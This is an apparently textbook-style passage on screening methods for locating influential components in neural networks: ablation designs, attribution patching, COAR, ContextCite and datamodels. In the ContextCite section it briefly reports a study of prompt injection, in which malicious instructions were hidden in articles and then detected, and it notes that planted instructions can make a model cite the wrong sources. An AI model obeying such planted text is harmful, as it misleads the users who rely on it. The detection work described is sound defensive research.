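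Even correct interactions can be hard to use. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that researchers struggle to interpret complex logical combinations of words. It also questions how well the human annotations support such combinations, because annotators marked a set of words without marking how they interact. On this view, SPEX's match with the HotpotQA labels shows that SPEX found relevant text, but not that it found the right logical relation between the parts.

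Other work is more favourable. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) describes SPEX and ProxySPEX as part of a practical way to explain large models through interactions, although calculating interactions exactly still takes a lot of compute. AIhub's *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (2026), a post by the methods' developers, treats ablating input features, training examples and internal components as versions of the same problem.

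Separate evidence supports sparsity itself, at least for inputs. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions closely reproduce a language model's output on all masked versions of an input. But testing every masked version is possible only with few candidates. Ten words have 1,024 possible interactions, and 5% of those is about 51. For 64 heads, 5% would be nearly a billion billion, so percentages from short inputs are little help in estimating how many terms a screen of heads would have to find.

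*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) gives conditions under which interactions should be sparse, including that the network doesn't rely on combinations of very many variables and that its average response doesn't fall too sharply as fewer variables remain visible. Masking half the words of a long review may meet the second condition, but switching off half of a language model's heads probably doesn't. The pruning experiment avoided this problem by ablating heads in only three layers at a time, so about 48 of the model's 1,024 heads were off in a typical run. It therefore couldn't detect a head in layer 2 that backs up one in layer 15.

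## Tests on attention heads, neurons and filters

Screening should save the most runs when the list of candidates is long, and a language model has very many parts to test. In 2024, Kramár and colleagues compared three screening methods with one-at-a-time testing and with gradients for finding the nodes that most affect a model's output. A node is one part of the network at one position in the text, and ablating it means replacing its value with the one it has on a second prompt.

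The tests used four models from the Pythia family, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In some experiments every neuron was a node, and in others the nodes were the queries, keys, values and outputs of the attention heads. (A head compares the query at each position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and the matches determine how much of each position's value goes into the output.) Pythia 12B has 36 layers of 40 heads, so a 15-token prompt has 86,400 attention nodes, four per head at each token. A 7-token prompt has about 5.2 million neuron nodes.

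One pair of prompts differed in the city named, Barcelona or Beijing, so the right country was Spain for one and China for the other. Another pair began "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar" and differed in who then gave someone a drink. A third consisted of two unrelated snippets of ordinary text. The researchers also used a set of 120 pairs similar to the drink prompts, and a set of 100 pairs in which the next word should be "a" or "an". The score was the negative logarithm of the probability of the right token, so it rises when an ablation makes the model worse at predicting that token.

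### Three screens and their older counterparts

Each of the three methods closely resembles a classical design:

| Method | Classical counterpart | Which nodes a run ablates | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsampling | random balance | each node independently, with a small probability | 1% or 3% of nodes |
| Blocks | two-stage group screening | one random group, later single nodes | groups of 2, 6, 20, 60 or 250 |
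| Hierarchical | repeated splitting | one random group, later its parts | splits into three, 2 to 12 levels |

Subsampling uses the random balance estimate, which is the average score with a node ablated minus the average score with it intact. Each run also draws its prompt pair at random, so the number of runs doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of pairs, as it does with Blocks and Hierarchical.

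Suppose each run ablates every node with probability *p*, and nodes interact only in pairs. Kramár and colleagues show that the expected estimate for node *n* is then

$$I(n) + p\sum_{n' \neq n}\sigma_{nn'},$$

where $I(n)$ is the effect of ablating node *n* alone and $\sigma_{nn'}$ is its interaction with node *n*′. For heads 30 and 31, the backup pair from earlier, the expected estimate is only −0.05 if the masks ablate 1% of the heads.

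The researchers treat the second term as a bias because they define a node's importance as the size of the effect of ablating it alone. By that definition, heads 30 and 31 are unimportant, and finding them would not improve a screen's score. This may partly explain why larger ablation shares consistently gave worse results.

Unlike Dorfman's procedure, Blocks has no cut-off. The experimenter measures every group, ranks the groups by effect size, and ablates the members of the top group one at a time, then those of the next group, until the budget runs out. For 5.2 million neurons, measuring every group before ablating the first single neuron takes about 20,600 runs with groups of 250 and 2.6 million with groups of 2.

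The Hierarchical method always splits the most promising group next. If only one of *N* nodes has an effect and each split makes *B* parts, finding that node takes about $B\log_B N$ runs. The number of runs is smallest when *B* = *e* ≈ 2.7, so Kramár and colleagues split groups into three. Finding one active neuron among 5.2 million would take about 42 runs. Unlike sequential bifurcation, the method measures every part directly instead of subtracting, but opposite effects can still cancel inside a group.

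### Counting the cost

Each method ranks the nodes. The experimenter then ablates them one at a time in that order to measure their true effects, which Kramár and colleagues call verification. The measure of a method's efficiency is the total number of forward passes, including those used for estimation, needed to verify the *K* nodes with the largest true effects. If the estimates take 1,000 passes and the last of the ten most important nodes is 40th in the ranking, the total for *K* = 10 is 1,040 passes. A perfect ranking that took no computation would need only 10. Each unimportant node ranked too high adds one pass, but an important node far down the ranking can add thousands.

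To compare methods with a single figure, the researchers divide the compute each method needs to find the top *K* nodes by the compute a perfect ranking would need, then average this ratio over all values of *K*. They average on a logarithmic scale and weight each *K* by 1/*K*, so finding the top ten nodes counts about as much as finding the top thousand.

Overall, the three screens beat one-at-a-time testing in random order, but attribution patching, the gradient method, clearly beat them all. The unrelated snippets of text were meant to be a harder test because the two prompts have little in common, but attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on them.

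Gradients have a large built-in advantage because one backward pass gives a slope for every node in the network, while a run with a mask gives only one number. Subsampling was also at a disadvantage because its analysis compared averages one node at a time, which gives much noisier estimates than a joint fit.

If 20 of the 5.2 million neurons affected the behaviour, with additive effects and no noise, lasso would need about 620 runs to identify them. It would probably need more if each run ablated 1% of the neurons, because each neuron would be ablated in only about six of the 620 runs. Attribution patching needs three passes to produce its estimates, so a better analysis of the ablation runs could reduce the difference but would be unlikely to eliminate it.

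### How attribution patching works and when it fails

Attribution patching treats the score as a straight-line function of each node's value. The estimated effect is

$$\hat I(n) = \big(n_{\text{second}} - n_{\text{original}}\big)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial n},$$

where $L$ is the score and the derivative is its slope on the original prompt. Two forward passes give the values of all the nodes on the two prompts, and one backward pass gives all the slopes. If a neuron's value falls from 2 to 0.5, and the score rises by 0.4 for each unit of the fall, the estimated effect is 0.6.

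The estimate can be far too small when an attention head is saturated, meaning that nearly all its weight is on one position. The weight on a position is an S-shaped function of how much better its key matches the query than the other keys do. If this advantage is 6, the weight is 0.998 and the curve is almost flat, with a slope of about 0.0025. If patching the key then reduces the advantage to −2, the linear estimate of the fall in weight is 0.02, but the actual fall is 0.88, about 45 times as large.

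Kramár and colleagues correct this by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for later steps. Doing this for all the queries and keys takes less computation than two more forward passes. On the city prompts, it removed most of the serious misses among the attention nodes.

Estimates can also fail when a node affects the output along several paths. Suppose the direct path raises the score by 1.0 and a path through a later layer lowers it by 0.8, so the true effect is 0.2. If the straight-line approximation overestimates the second effect by a quarter, the estimated total is zero and the node drops to the bottom of the ranking.

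GradDrop addresses this by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer blocked, and averaging the absolute values of the estimates. In the example, blocking the later layer leaves only the direct path and gives an estimate of 1.0. If the other layers play no part, the average in a 36-layer model is about 0.03. This is still well below 0.2, but it moves the node above others whose estimates are close to zero.

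The evidence that cancellation causes these misses is mixed. The researchers examined the three worst misses among the neurons that GradDrop rescued on the city prompts. In two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, as expected if cancellation were the cause. The median ratio was 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The third neuron had no direct effect, so a direct path can't have contributed to that miss.

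AtP\* is attribution patching with both corrections. Kramár and colleagues recommend it for a single pair of prompts. Over many pairs, GradDrop helps less, because paths that cancel on one pair often don't cancel on another. For sets of pairs, they recommend only the attention correction for queries and keys, and neither correction for neurons.

On the drink prompts, AtP\* ranked nodes noticeably worse when the true effects were measured by restoring nodes instead of ablating them, and the researchers have no satisfactory explanation. This matters because restoring nodes reveals backup components that ablating single nodes misses.

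### Using random masks to check a gradient ranking

No gradient method can guarantee that it has found every important node. Kramár and colleagues use Subsampling to put an upper limit on the effect of any node that AtP\* missed. They set aside the top nodes in the AtP\* ranking (1,024 in their examples) and ablate random subsets of the rest. For each remaining node, they compare the average score with and without that node ablated.

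The researchers start by assuming that a node's effect is at least θ, rather than zero as in an ordinary test. They then look for evidence that the effect is smaller, using Welch's *t*-test for the difference between two averages. The upper limit is the smallest θ for which they can reject this assumption for every remaining node.

Setting aside the top nodes makes the limit much tighter, because large effects cause most of the scatter in random balance. Suppose the squared effects of the remaining nodes add up to 1 and measurement noise is negligible. After 10,000 runs, each node's estimate has a standard deviation of 0.01. Among about 85,000 nodes, the largest estimate will be about 4.4 standard deviations from zero by chance, and 99% confidence adds another 2.3, so the upper limit is about 0.07. A single remaining node with an effect of 3 would raise the sum of squares to 10 and roughly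 triple the scatter for the others, and its own large estimate would stand out.

Kramár and colleagues show two examples. In one, AtP\* had missed a fairly large node, and the limit settled near that node's true effect reasonably early. In the other, a set of many prompt pairs, AtP\* had missed no large node, and the limit kept falling as they added runs. The check on that set took much less computation than verifying 1,024 nodes on every pair.

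The limit assumes that the test's scores are roughly normal, and they usually were when the researchers checked. It also applies to average effects when about 1% to 3% of the nodes are off, so two nodes that back each other up could each pass the test and still matter a lot together.

### Fitting additive models to filters and weights

In 2024, Shah and colleagues also published COAR (component attribution via regression), a method based on random masks. They wanted to predict what happens when many components are ablated at once, rather than rank the effects of single ablations. COAR ablates a few per cent of the components at random in each run, then estimates all the effects together with linear regression.

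Most of their tests used image classifiers whose components were filters, small grids of weights that respond to patterns in an image. The score for each image was the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any wrong class. They also tried two language models, with rows of weights as components. To test the fitted models, they drew new random masks and calculated the correlation between predicted and measured scores, averaged over many inputs. The table gives the results for new masks that ablated the same share of components as the original masks.

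| Network and task | Components | Share ablated | Runs | Runs per component | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, small images | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 | 22 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50, photographs | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 | 4.4 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, children's stories | 64,512 weight rows | 2.5% | 200,000 | 3.1 | 0.85 |
| Phi-2, yes/no questions | 55,552 blocks of ten rows | 2.5% | 100,000 | 1.8 | 0.66 |

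For a third image classifier, a vision transformer with 82,944 weight rows, the researchers used 200,000 runs, or 2.4 per row. They can score each ablated network on every test image, so they don't need new runs for each image.

For ResNet-50, the best alternative was to ablate each filter separately and add up the effects, but this reached a correlation of only 0.34. A gradient approximation to those individual effects did no better. Shah and colleagues also adapted two methods that trace gradients through a network's internal values, and both had low correlations on all three image classifiers.

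Gradients easily outperformed the alternatives in the tests by Kramár and colleagues but were outperformed here, mainly because the two sets of tests were estimating different effects. A gradient on the intact network approximates the effect of a small change to one part. When 1,136 filters (5% of ResNet-50's) are off at once, each remaining filter may matter more or less than it did in the intact network. COAR estimates a filter's average effect under those conditions. Random masks are therefore better for experiments that remove many parts, while gradients are better for finding single nodes to study in the intact network.

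A correlation of 0.65 corresponds to about 42% of the variation in the scores. The network always gives the same output for the same image and mask, so the rest must come from interactions or from errors in the estimated effects. If the fit is ordinary least squares, the standard formula for its errors suggests that unlimited runs would raise the share to only about 53%. Interactions would then account for roughly half of the variation, even with 95% of the filters intact. The same formula predicts that cutting the number of runs to a fifth would lower the correlation for ResNet-18 by about 0.06, close to the measured drop of 0.05.

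### COAR with fewer runs than filters

None of these experiments was strictly a screen, because each used more runs than components. But Shah and colleagues repeated the analysis for the two filter networks with a half, a fifth and a tenth of the runs. For ResNet-50, the two smallest designs used 20,000 and 10,000 runs, fewer than the network's 22,720 filters, so they are supersaturated.

With 20,000 runs, COAR still predicted the effects of new ablations better than single-filter effects did, even though measuring every single-filter effect takes more runs (22,721). For ResNet-18, COAR also outperformed single-filter effects with a tenth of its original runs, but that was 5,000 runs for 2,306 filters, about twice as many as testing each filter once.

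The ResNet-50 result is encouraging for supersaturated masks on a real network, but it concerns prediction, not support recovery (identifying which filters are active). With fewer runs than filters, least squares may spread each active filter's effect over many inert ones, as it did with heads in the 64-head example, which would make its estimates a poor basis for a shortlist.

Shah and colleagues chose their masks at random for simplicity, and mention that a more careful choice might need fewer runs. The lower bound for supersaturated designs limits how much a better choice could reduce the correlations between filters. When written in terms of correlations, the bound applies whatever share of the filters each run ablates. With 20,000 masks for 22,720 filters, the typical correlation between two filters could at best fall to about a third of what random masks give, and with 10,000 masks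 to about three quarters.

The possible gains in the first case are large, but the bound doesn't guarantee that masks ablating 5% of the filters can reach them. Searching for a design of this size would also take a lot of computation, and the masks can't reduce the scatter from interactions, which seems considerable in this network.

### Are the effects sparse?

Supersaturated screens depend on effect sparsity, and the choice of prompts can create some of it. The two drink prompts share their first ten tokens. In these models, information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so every node at those ten positions has the same value on both prompts, and patching it changes nothing. As a result, two thirds of the 86,400 attention nodes in Pythia 12B can have no effect. The unrelated snippets of text differ from the first word onward, so nearly any node could have an effect.

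The editing experiments by Shah and colleagues show that a few filters can control a particular behaviour. They used COAR to find filters whose ablation would change the scores of chosen target images without affecting other images:

- Ablating 3 of the 22,720 filters in ResNet-50 corrected its answer for one photograph from "keyboard" to "ballpoint pen".
- Ablating 8 filters lowered the same network's accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20%, while its overall accuracy hardly changed.
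- In a ResNet-18 trained to call images with a small blue square "airplane", ablating 25 filters raised accuracy on images with the square from 37% to 84%. Accuracy on normal images changed by at most 1 percentage point.

But the other filters may still have an effect. The method selects filters that matter much more for the target images than for other images, so it misses filters that matter for every image. A filter can also contribute a little to an answer without being needed to change it.

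Small contributions matter for screening because there can be many of them. If 10,000 neurons each change the score by 0.01, they add as much scatter to a random balance estimate as one neuron that changes it by 1. Setting aside the nodes with the largest effects or fitting a short list of neurons cannot remove this part of the scatter.

Researchers can also look for sparsity by testing the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Kramár and colleagues cite autoencoders with 10 to 20 active features at each position for a layer of 500 neurons. Features that are inactive on both prompts can't have an effect, so the list of candidates becomes 20 to 50 times shorter. It is still unclear whether autoencoders this sparse can describe the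 largest models accurately enough.

### What newer circuit studies add

Since 2024, much of the work on finding components has focused on circuits, the sets of connected parts that researchers think produce a behaviour. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) examined whether examples of the same task use the same parts, and whether different tasks use different parts. They compared five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions.

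Li and Subramani scored parts with two fast methods, EAP-IG and RelP. EAP-IG extends attribution patching by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts, which should help with saturated attention. RelP passes a different signal backwards through the network instead of the gradient. For each of 1,000 examples per task, Li and Subramani kept the highest-scoring 10% of parts, then formed the task's circuit from the parts kept in at least half of the examples. They did this once with whole attention heads and MLP blocks (234 to 1,188 per model) and once with individual neurons (at least 229,000).

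With EAP-IG, a median of 88.6% of an example's top heads and blocks belonged to the task's circuit, but only 3.9% of its top neurons did. A screen of neurons can therefore give a different shortlist for every prompt. Averaging over many prompts would mostly find neurons that affect all of them and miss those that have a large effect on a few. Kramár and colleagues noticed the same problem with nodes that responded only to a particular name.

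With EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit, compared with 29.4 points for circuits of neurons. In one Llama model, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. So a screen of large components may mostly find those that the model needs for any task.

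An experimenter can reduce this problem by scoring a second, unrelated task under the same masks and looking for components that affect the two tasks differently. Shah and colleagues similarly compared target images with other images to choose which filters to ablate.

The two scoring methods also disagreed, with an average rank correlation of only 0.36 between their scores for the same components. The circuits they found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, measured as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so the choice of method affected the list of components more than the choice of task did.

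This disagreement is a good reason to follow up fast estimates with real ablations. For the model with 1,188 components, each method's top 10% is about 119 components, so testing both lists one component at a time would take at most about 240 runs per prompt. Testing a few random masks of the remaining components could then show whether both methods had missed something.

The study provides little evidence about sparsity, because Li and Subramani fixed the size of each example's circuit in advance. They chose neurons as units partly because Arora and colleagues argued in 2026 that circuits are sparse in terms of neurons. But they compared each circuit with a random set of the same size because they expected removing any parts to do some damage. If only a few parts had any effect, removing a random set of the others would do no damage.

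In one Gemma model, sparse autoencoder features were about as specific to a task as neurons and only slightly more consistent across examples, so changing the unit didn't solve both problems.

### When to use ablations instead of gradients

Gradients are usually the better first step when there are many small components to test. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) still presents attribution patching as the efficient approximation to patching every component separately. But ablation has an advantage in several situations.

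A straight line is less likely to predict the result of patching when the candidates are large, because replacing the output of a whole layer changes much more than replacing that of one neuron. Cirillo and colleagues give an example with a vision transformer that classifies sounds from spectrograms. They ran it on a recording of rain and patched in the output of one feed-forward module at a time from a recording of a vacuum cleaner. Patching the first module raised the logit for "vacuum cleaner" from 0.002 to 7.753. Patching any one of the first three changed the answer from rain to vacuum cleaner. This network has only 12 such modules, so the experimenter can test them all.

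Large components such as layers become numerous enough to need screening when the experimenter tests them separately at each position in the text. A model with 36 layers has 36,000 combinations of layer and position on a prompt of 1,000 tokens. Kramár and colleagues tested only small nodes, but they suggest using their screening methods in cases like this when ordinary patching would take too long. They recommend Blocks for one pair of prompts, because the results are easy to understand, and Subsampling for a set of prompts.

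The choice of score can also rule out gradients. Accuracy changes only when the model gives a different answer, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The same is true of whether a program written by the model passes its tests. A researcher can use a smooth score such as the logit difference instead, but it may rank the components differently. Ablation works with any score, so Butler and colleagues could use accuracy directly in their head-pruning test.

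Gradients may also be unavailable. Software built for running models quickly often supports only forward passes, and a backward pass needs extra memory to store the intermediate values of every layer.

Finally, the experimenter may care about joint effects. Random masks can reveal interactions between components if they ablate enough of them, whereas a single gradient gives only one number per component and doesn't show which components interact.

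## Tests on prompt passages and training data

A sentence in a prompt is easier to ablate than an attention head, because the experimenter can just delete it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) used such deletions to find which sentences of a long prompt cause a model to make a particular statement. A sentence can cause a statement without supporting it. For example, if the model misreads a sentence and gives the wrong year, that sentence caused the error even though nothing in the prompt supports that year.

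### Thirty-two versions of a prompt

ContextCite is a random balance design with a lasso fit:

1. Split the supplied text into sources, usually sentences, and choose a statement from the model's response.
2. Delete each source with probability one half, independently of the others.
3. Calculate the probability *p* that the model would produce the same statement from the shortened prompt, and convert it to log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).
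4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 32 times, fit a lasso to the log-odds, and rank the sources by their coefficients.

In step 3, the experimenter only needs the probability of the original answer, so the model doesn't write a new one. The same runs can therefore score every statement in the original answer. As with the logit difference, effects are more likely to add up on this scale than as probabilities.

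In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica using a text of 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer. The scores formed four clusters, one for each combination of these two sentences being present or absent. The effect of deleting both was nearly equal to the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain why 32 runs can be enough by citing the result that the lasso needs a number of runs proportional to *k* log *d*, where *d* is the number of sources and *k* is the number that are relevant. By the lasso threshold given earlier, a text of 98 sentences needs roughly 18 runs if two sentences are relevant, 27 if three are and 36 if four are. The longest text in their tests had 872 sentences, but it would still need only about 27 runs if two were relevant.

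The method depends on few sentences being relevant. The researchers counted a sentence as relevant if deleting it changed the probability of the statement by a factor of at least two. In news summaries and answers to search questions, the number of relevant sentences was often small, even for long texts. But they deleted one sentence at a time, so the count leaves out sentences that repeat each other.

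### How well the rankings held up

The main tests used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. TyDi QA contains questions about a whole Wikipedia article, with 166 sentences on average. HotpotQA questions require facts from several short documents, with 42 sentences in total, and CNN DailyMail involves summarising a news article of about 32 sentences. ContextCite therefore needs many fewer runs than deleting each sentence in turn on the Wikipedia articles, but about as many on the average news article.

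Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured how far the log-probability of a statement fell when they deleted the one, three or five highest-ranked sentences. They also used the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores for new random deletions. They compared ContextCite with deleting one sentence at a time, average attention weights, gradient size, and similarity in meaning between the sentence and the statement.

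With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or outperformed all of these on both Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, and more runs could improve it. It is better than one-at-a-time deletion at predicting what happens when several sentences are missing, but it can't outperform deletion at finding the single most important sentence, which deletion measures directly. Attention weights did nearly as well on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini, so they are a risky substitute on a model where nobody has checked them.

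The researchers also hid malicious instructions in articles and used ContextCite to look for them. It ranked the hidden instruction first in 90% of hand-written attacks on Phi-3-mini, 85% of attacks that a computer search optimised for the same model, and 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. The two Phi-3-mini sets had only about 20 attacks each. Such attacks are an easy case for a screen because a single sentence has a very large effect.

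ContextCite predicted less accurately when the researchers used words instead of sentences as sources. They suggest that a statement may depend on many words, and that words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do. Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of its neighbours. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", deleting the second sentence makes "he" refer to John.

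Repeated information is a more general problem, because each copy can make up for the loss of the others, as redundant heads do. If *r* sentences state the same fact and the log-odds fall by *L* only when all of them are missing, each copy has an average effect of $L/2^{r-1}$, which is *L*/2 for two copies and *L*/16 for five. ContextCite can therefore find a fact that appears twice but may miss one that appears five times. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend setting aside a few runs to check the predictions.

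### Replacing deletions with derivatives

ContextCite takes at least 32 times as much computation as the original response, so later researchers have looked for methods that need less. Gradients take little computation, but *TracLLM* (2025) reports that they are too noisy to trace a response reliably. Asking the model to cite its sources also takes little computation, but an attacker can plant instructions that make it cite the wrong text. *SelfCite* (2025) trains models to write better citations, using the effects of deletions as the reward.

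Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) object in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that fitted models like ContextCite's have no accuracy guarantee and can fail when passages interact. The objection is fair, because the proof of the *k* log *d* result assumes an additive response with few relevant sources.

Their alternative estimates the effect of deleting each token on its own. They give each token a deletion value from 0 (present) to 1 (deleted), using partial masking of the attention scores. As in attribution patching, one backward pass gives the slope for every deletion value. The method then adds estimates of the curvature and higher-order terms, obtained by differentiating the gradient along random combinations of the deletion values.

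The number of model evaluations does not depend on the length of the prompt. For an error of about ε, it grows as

$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon},$$

so halving the error slightly more than doubles the work. This is possible because the total squared uncertainty over all tokens stays bounded however long the prompt is. Only about 1/ε tokens can have large uncertainties, and the algorithm deletes those individually to measure their effects directly. Liaw and colleagues prove that no method using the same kinds of derivatives can do better by more than a constant factor.

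The guarantee requires stability, meaning that the higher-order terms shrink quickly. The researchers found a pattern consistent with stability in a small language model, and their estimates were accurate on a small retrieval task with Llama-3.2-1B. These results are limited evidence about larger models. The method also needs access to the network's derivatives. It estimates the effect of a single deletion, so even a perfect estimate would miss a fact that two passages state. Random deletions are a better choice when the experimenter expects repeated facts.

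### Datamodels

Ablating training data requires training a new model for each run. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) had already used almost the same procedure as ContextCite to study image classifiers. The researchers trained many networks on random subsets of the training images and scored each network on a test image by the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. For each test image, they then fitted a lasso, called a datamodel, that predicts this score from which training images are in the subset.

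The experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, and Functional Map of the World, a satellite image dataset with 21,404. The table gives the number of networks trained.

| Share of images kept | CIFAR-10 | Functional Map of the World |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 | none |
| 20% | 750,000 | 375,000 |
| 50% | 300,000 | 150,000 |
| 75% | 600,000 | 300,000 |

This was feasible because a network took 17 seconds to train on half of CIFAR-10. At that speed, a machine with eight processors can train 300,000 networks in about a week. The same networks can then be reused for every test image.

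The 300,000 networks trained on halves of CIFAR-10, which Butler and colleagues later reused, were too many to count as a screen because they outnumbered the 50,000 training images. But a lasso fitted to only 10,000 networks predicted new scores better than ordinary least squares fitted to all 300,000. The lasso penalty tends to set many of the images' weights to zero, so this result suggests that each prediction depends mainly on a small share of the images.

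To test the datamodels, Ilyas and colleagues predicted scores for new random halves of CIFAR-10 and compared them with the average scores of 100 networks trained on each half. The correlation was above 0.99. This figure pools many test images, so it partly reflects differences in difficulty between images, but they also found a strong relationship for individual images.

Removing chosen images is a harder test, because the resulting training sets are very different from random halves. The researchers removed between 10 and 1,280 images at a time, using several rules to choose them. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.96 for CIFAR-10 and 0.90 for the satellite images.

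They also searched for the smallest set of training images whose removal makes the network misclassify a given test image. Using datamodels, they found a set of fewer than 40 for 20% of the test images. The best alternative, out of a group that included two gradient methods, needed more than 600. Retraining without the chosen images confirmed the misclassification in over 90% of the 300 cases. These tests support the shortlists as well as the predictions, although they don't show that every image on a shortlist was necessary.

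No share of the training data was best for every purpose. Small subsets make duplicates easier to find, just as ablating more heads per run makes a backup pair easier to find. But networks trained on small subsets are also weaker, and may behave differently from a network trained on all the data.

### Noise between retrainings

Scores also vary with the random seed of each retraining. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) measured this variation in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. They trained ResNet-9 on 300 random halves of CIFAR-10, with 40 seeds for each half. They also fine-tuned BERT on QNLI, a question-answering dataset, and GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, using 400 random halves and 20 seeds for each.

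Let *v* be the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets. If the experimenter averages *R* retrainings for each subset, a method whose true correlation with the scores is *c* will appear to have a correlation of only

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + v/R}}.$$

The last two columns of the table show what this formula gives for a perfect method (*c* = 1).

| Model and data | *v* | One retraining per subset | Five retrainings per subset |
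|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| BERT, QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

For CIFAR-10, the seed therefore matters more than which half of the data the network is trained on. The two language models started from pre-trained weights, which probably explains much of the difference.

With a fixed budget of *N* retrainings, the experimenter can either repeat each subset or try more subsets. For finding active candidates, new subsets are better. The formula for random balance, rewritten for *N*/*R* subsets with *R* seeds each, gives the variance of an estimated effect as

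$$\frac{(v + R)\sum_k \beta_k^2}{N}.$$

Using five seeds instead of one multiplies this by 1.9 for CIFAR-10 and by 4.4 for QNLI. A joint fit that accounts for the other candidates' effects reduces the penalty for repeating, but more subsets still help separate the candidates.

Checking a method's predictions, however, does require some repeats. Two retrainings per subset are enough to estimate the variance between seeds, and Vary and colleagues subtract its contribution when they calculate the correlation. In their tests, this reproduced the usual five-seed score with a fifth to a half as many retrainings. They also correct a bias in rank correlations calculated from few subsets. With that correction, estimates from 32 subsets were as accurate as uncorrected estimates from 96.

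Seed noise is also the main reason not to test training examples one at a time. Suppose 400 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images matter equally for a test image, and choose units so that the standard deviation between random halves is 1. Each of the 400 images then has an effect of 0.1, while the standard deviation between seeds is 1.85. Leaving out one image to estimate its effect with a standard error of 0.025 would take about 11,000 retrainings with the image and 11,000 without it. About 22,000 retrainings on random halves could in principle estimate every image's effect with the same precision.

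Identifying which 400 images matter takes more retrainings. If the penalty shrinks each effect by 0.05, the lasso threshold is about 127,000 retrainings, compared with about 8,600 without seed noise. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why Ilyas and colleagues needed so many networks even though few images may matter for each prediction.

### Groups of training data

No one can train a large language model 100,000 times, so experimenters have to test groups of documents, such as all those from one website, on one topic, or with a particular feature. This is group screening, but the groups can be meaningful in themselves. If removing one website's documents stops the behaviour, the experimenter may not need to know which document was responsible.

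Grouping also makes effects easier to measure. In the CIFAR-10 illustration, ten images with additive effects of 0.1 each have a joint effect of 1. The number of retrainings needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so testing all ten together takes a hundredth as many retrainings as testing one image to the same relative precision. Near-duplicates should go in the same group so that one can't make up for the removal of another. Opposite effects within a group can still cancel.

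Removing a large group also leaves less data to train on, which may itself change the behaviour. Ilyas and colleagues avoided this by giving every subset the same number of images. If the groups differ in size, the experimenter can compare the result with that of removing the same amount of data at random, or replace the removed documents with others.

*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of training data whose effects depend on each other. In one task, a small transformer had to apply three steps in order, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3 to the number 2. Some of the 24 groups taught the same step and could replace each other, but a model needed groups for different steps to solve a whole problem. The researchers trained a separate transformer from scratch for each of up to 1,024 subsets of the groups, out of about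 16.8 million possible subsets.

They compared ordinary additive and pairwise models with two tensor models, which write the score as a compact combination of products with one factor for each group. An example shows why this can help. Suppose a problem needs at least one of groups 1, 2 and 3 and at least one of groups 4, 5 and 6. Let $z_j$ be 1 if group *j* is present and 0 if it is missing. The model solves the problem when

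$$\big[1-(1-z_1)(1-z_2)(1-z_3)\big]\big[1-(1-z_4)(1-z_5)(1-z_6)\big] = 1.$$

Multiplying this out fully gives 49 terms. One of them involves all six groups, so a model limited to pairs of groups can't represent it. Treating each (1 − $z_j$) as a unit reduces the expression to four products.

The table shows the normalised squared error for new subsets. The last column shows the error, after fitting to 1,024 subsets, in predicting what happens when every group that teaches one necessary step is missing.

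| Fitted model | 512 subsets | 1,024 subsets | Joint removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate effects | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| Separate effects and pairs | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| Tensor model: sum of products | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.94 |
| Tensor model: chain of factors | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.40 |

Doubling the number of retrainings barely improved the additive model, because its error came from the model's form rather than a shortage of data.

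The researchers designed this task to have strong interactions, and the gains were smaller in more ordinary settings. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on different selections of facts about sport and music. The additive model explained 58% of the variation in the scores for new subsets and the sum-of-products model explained 67%, although the results varied by several percentage points depending on how the data was split. For a news classifier fitted to 128 subsets, the typical error in the groups' main effects was 17.0% with the additive model and 16.3% with the better tensor model. Adding pairwise terms raised the error to 20.1%.

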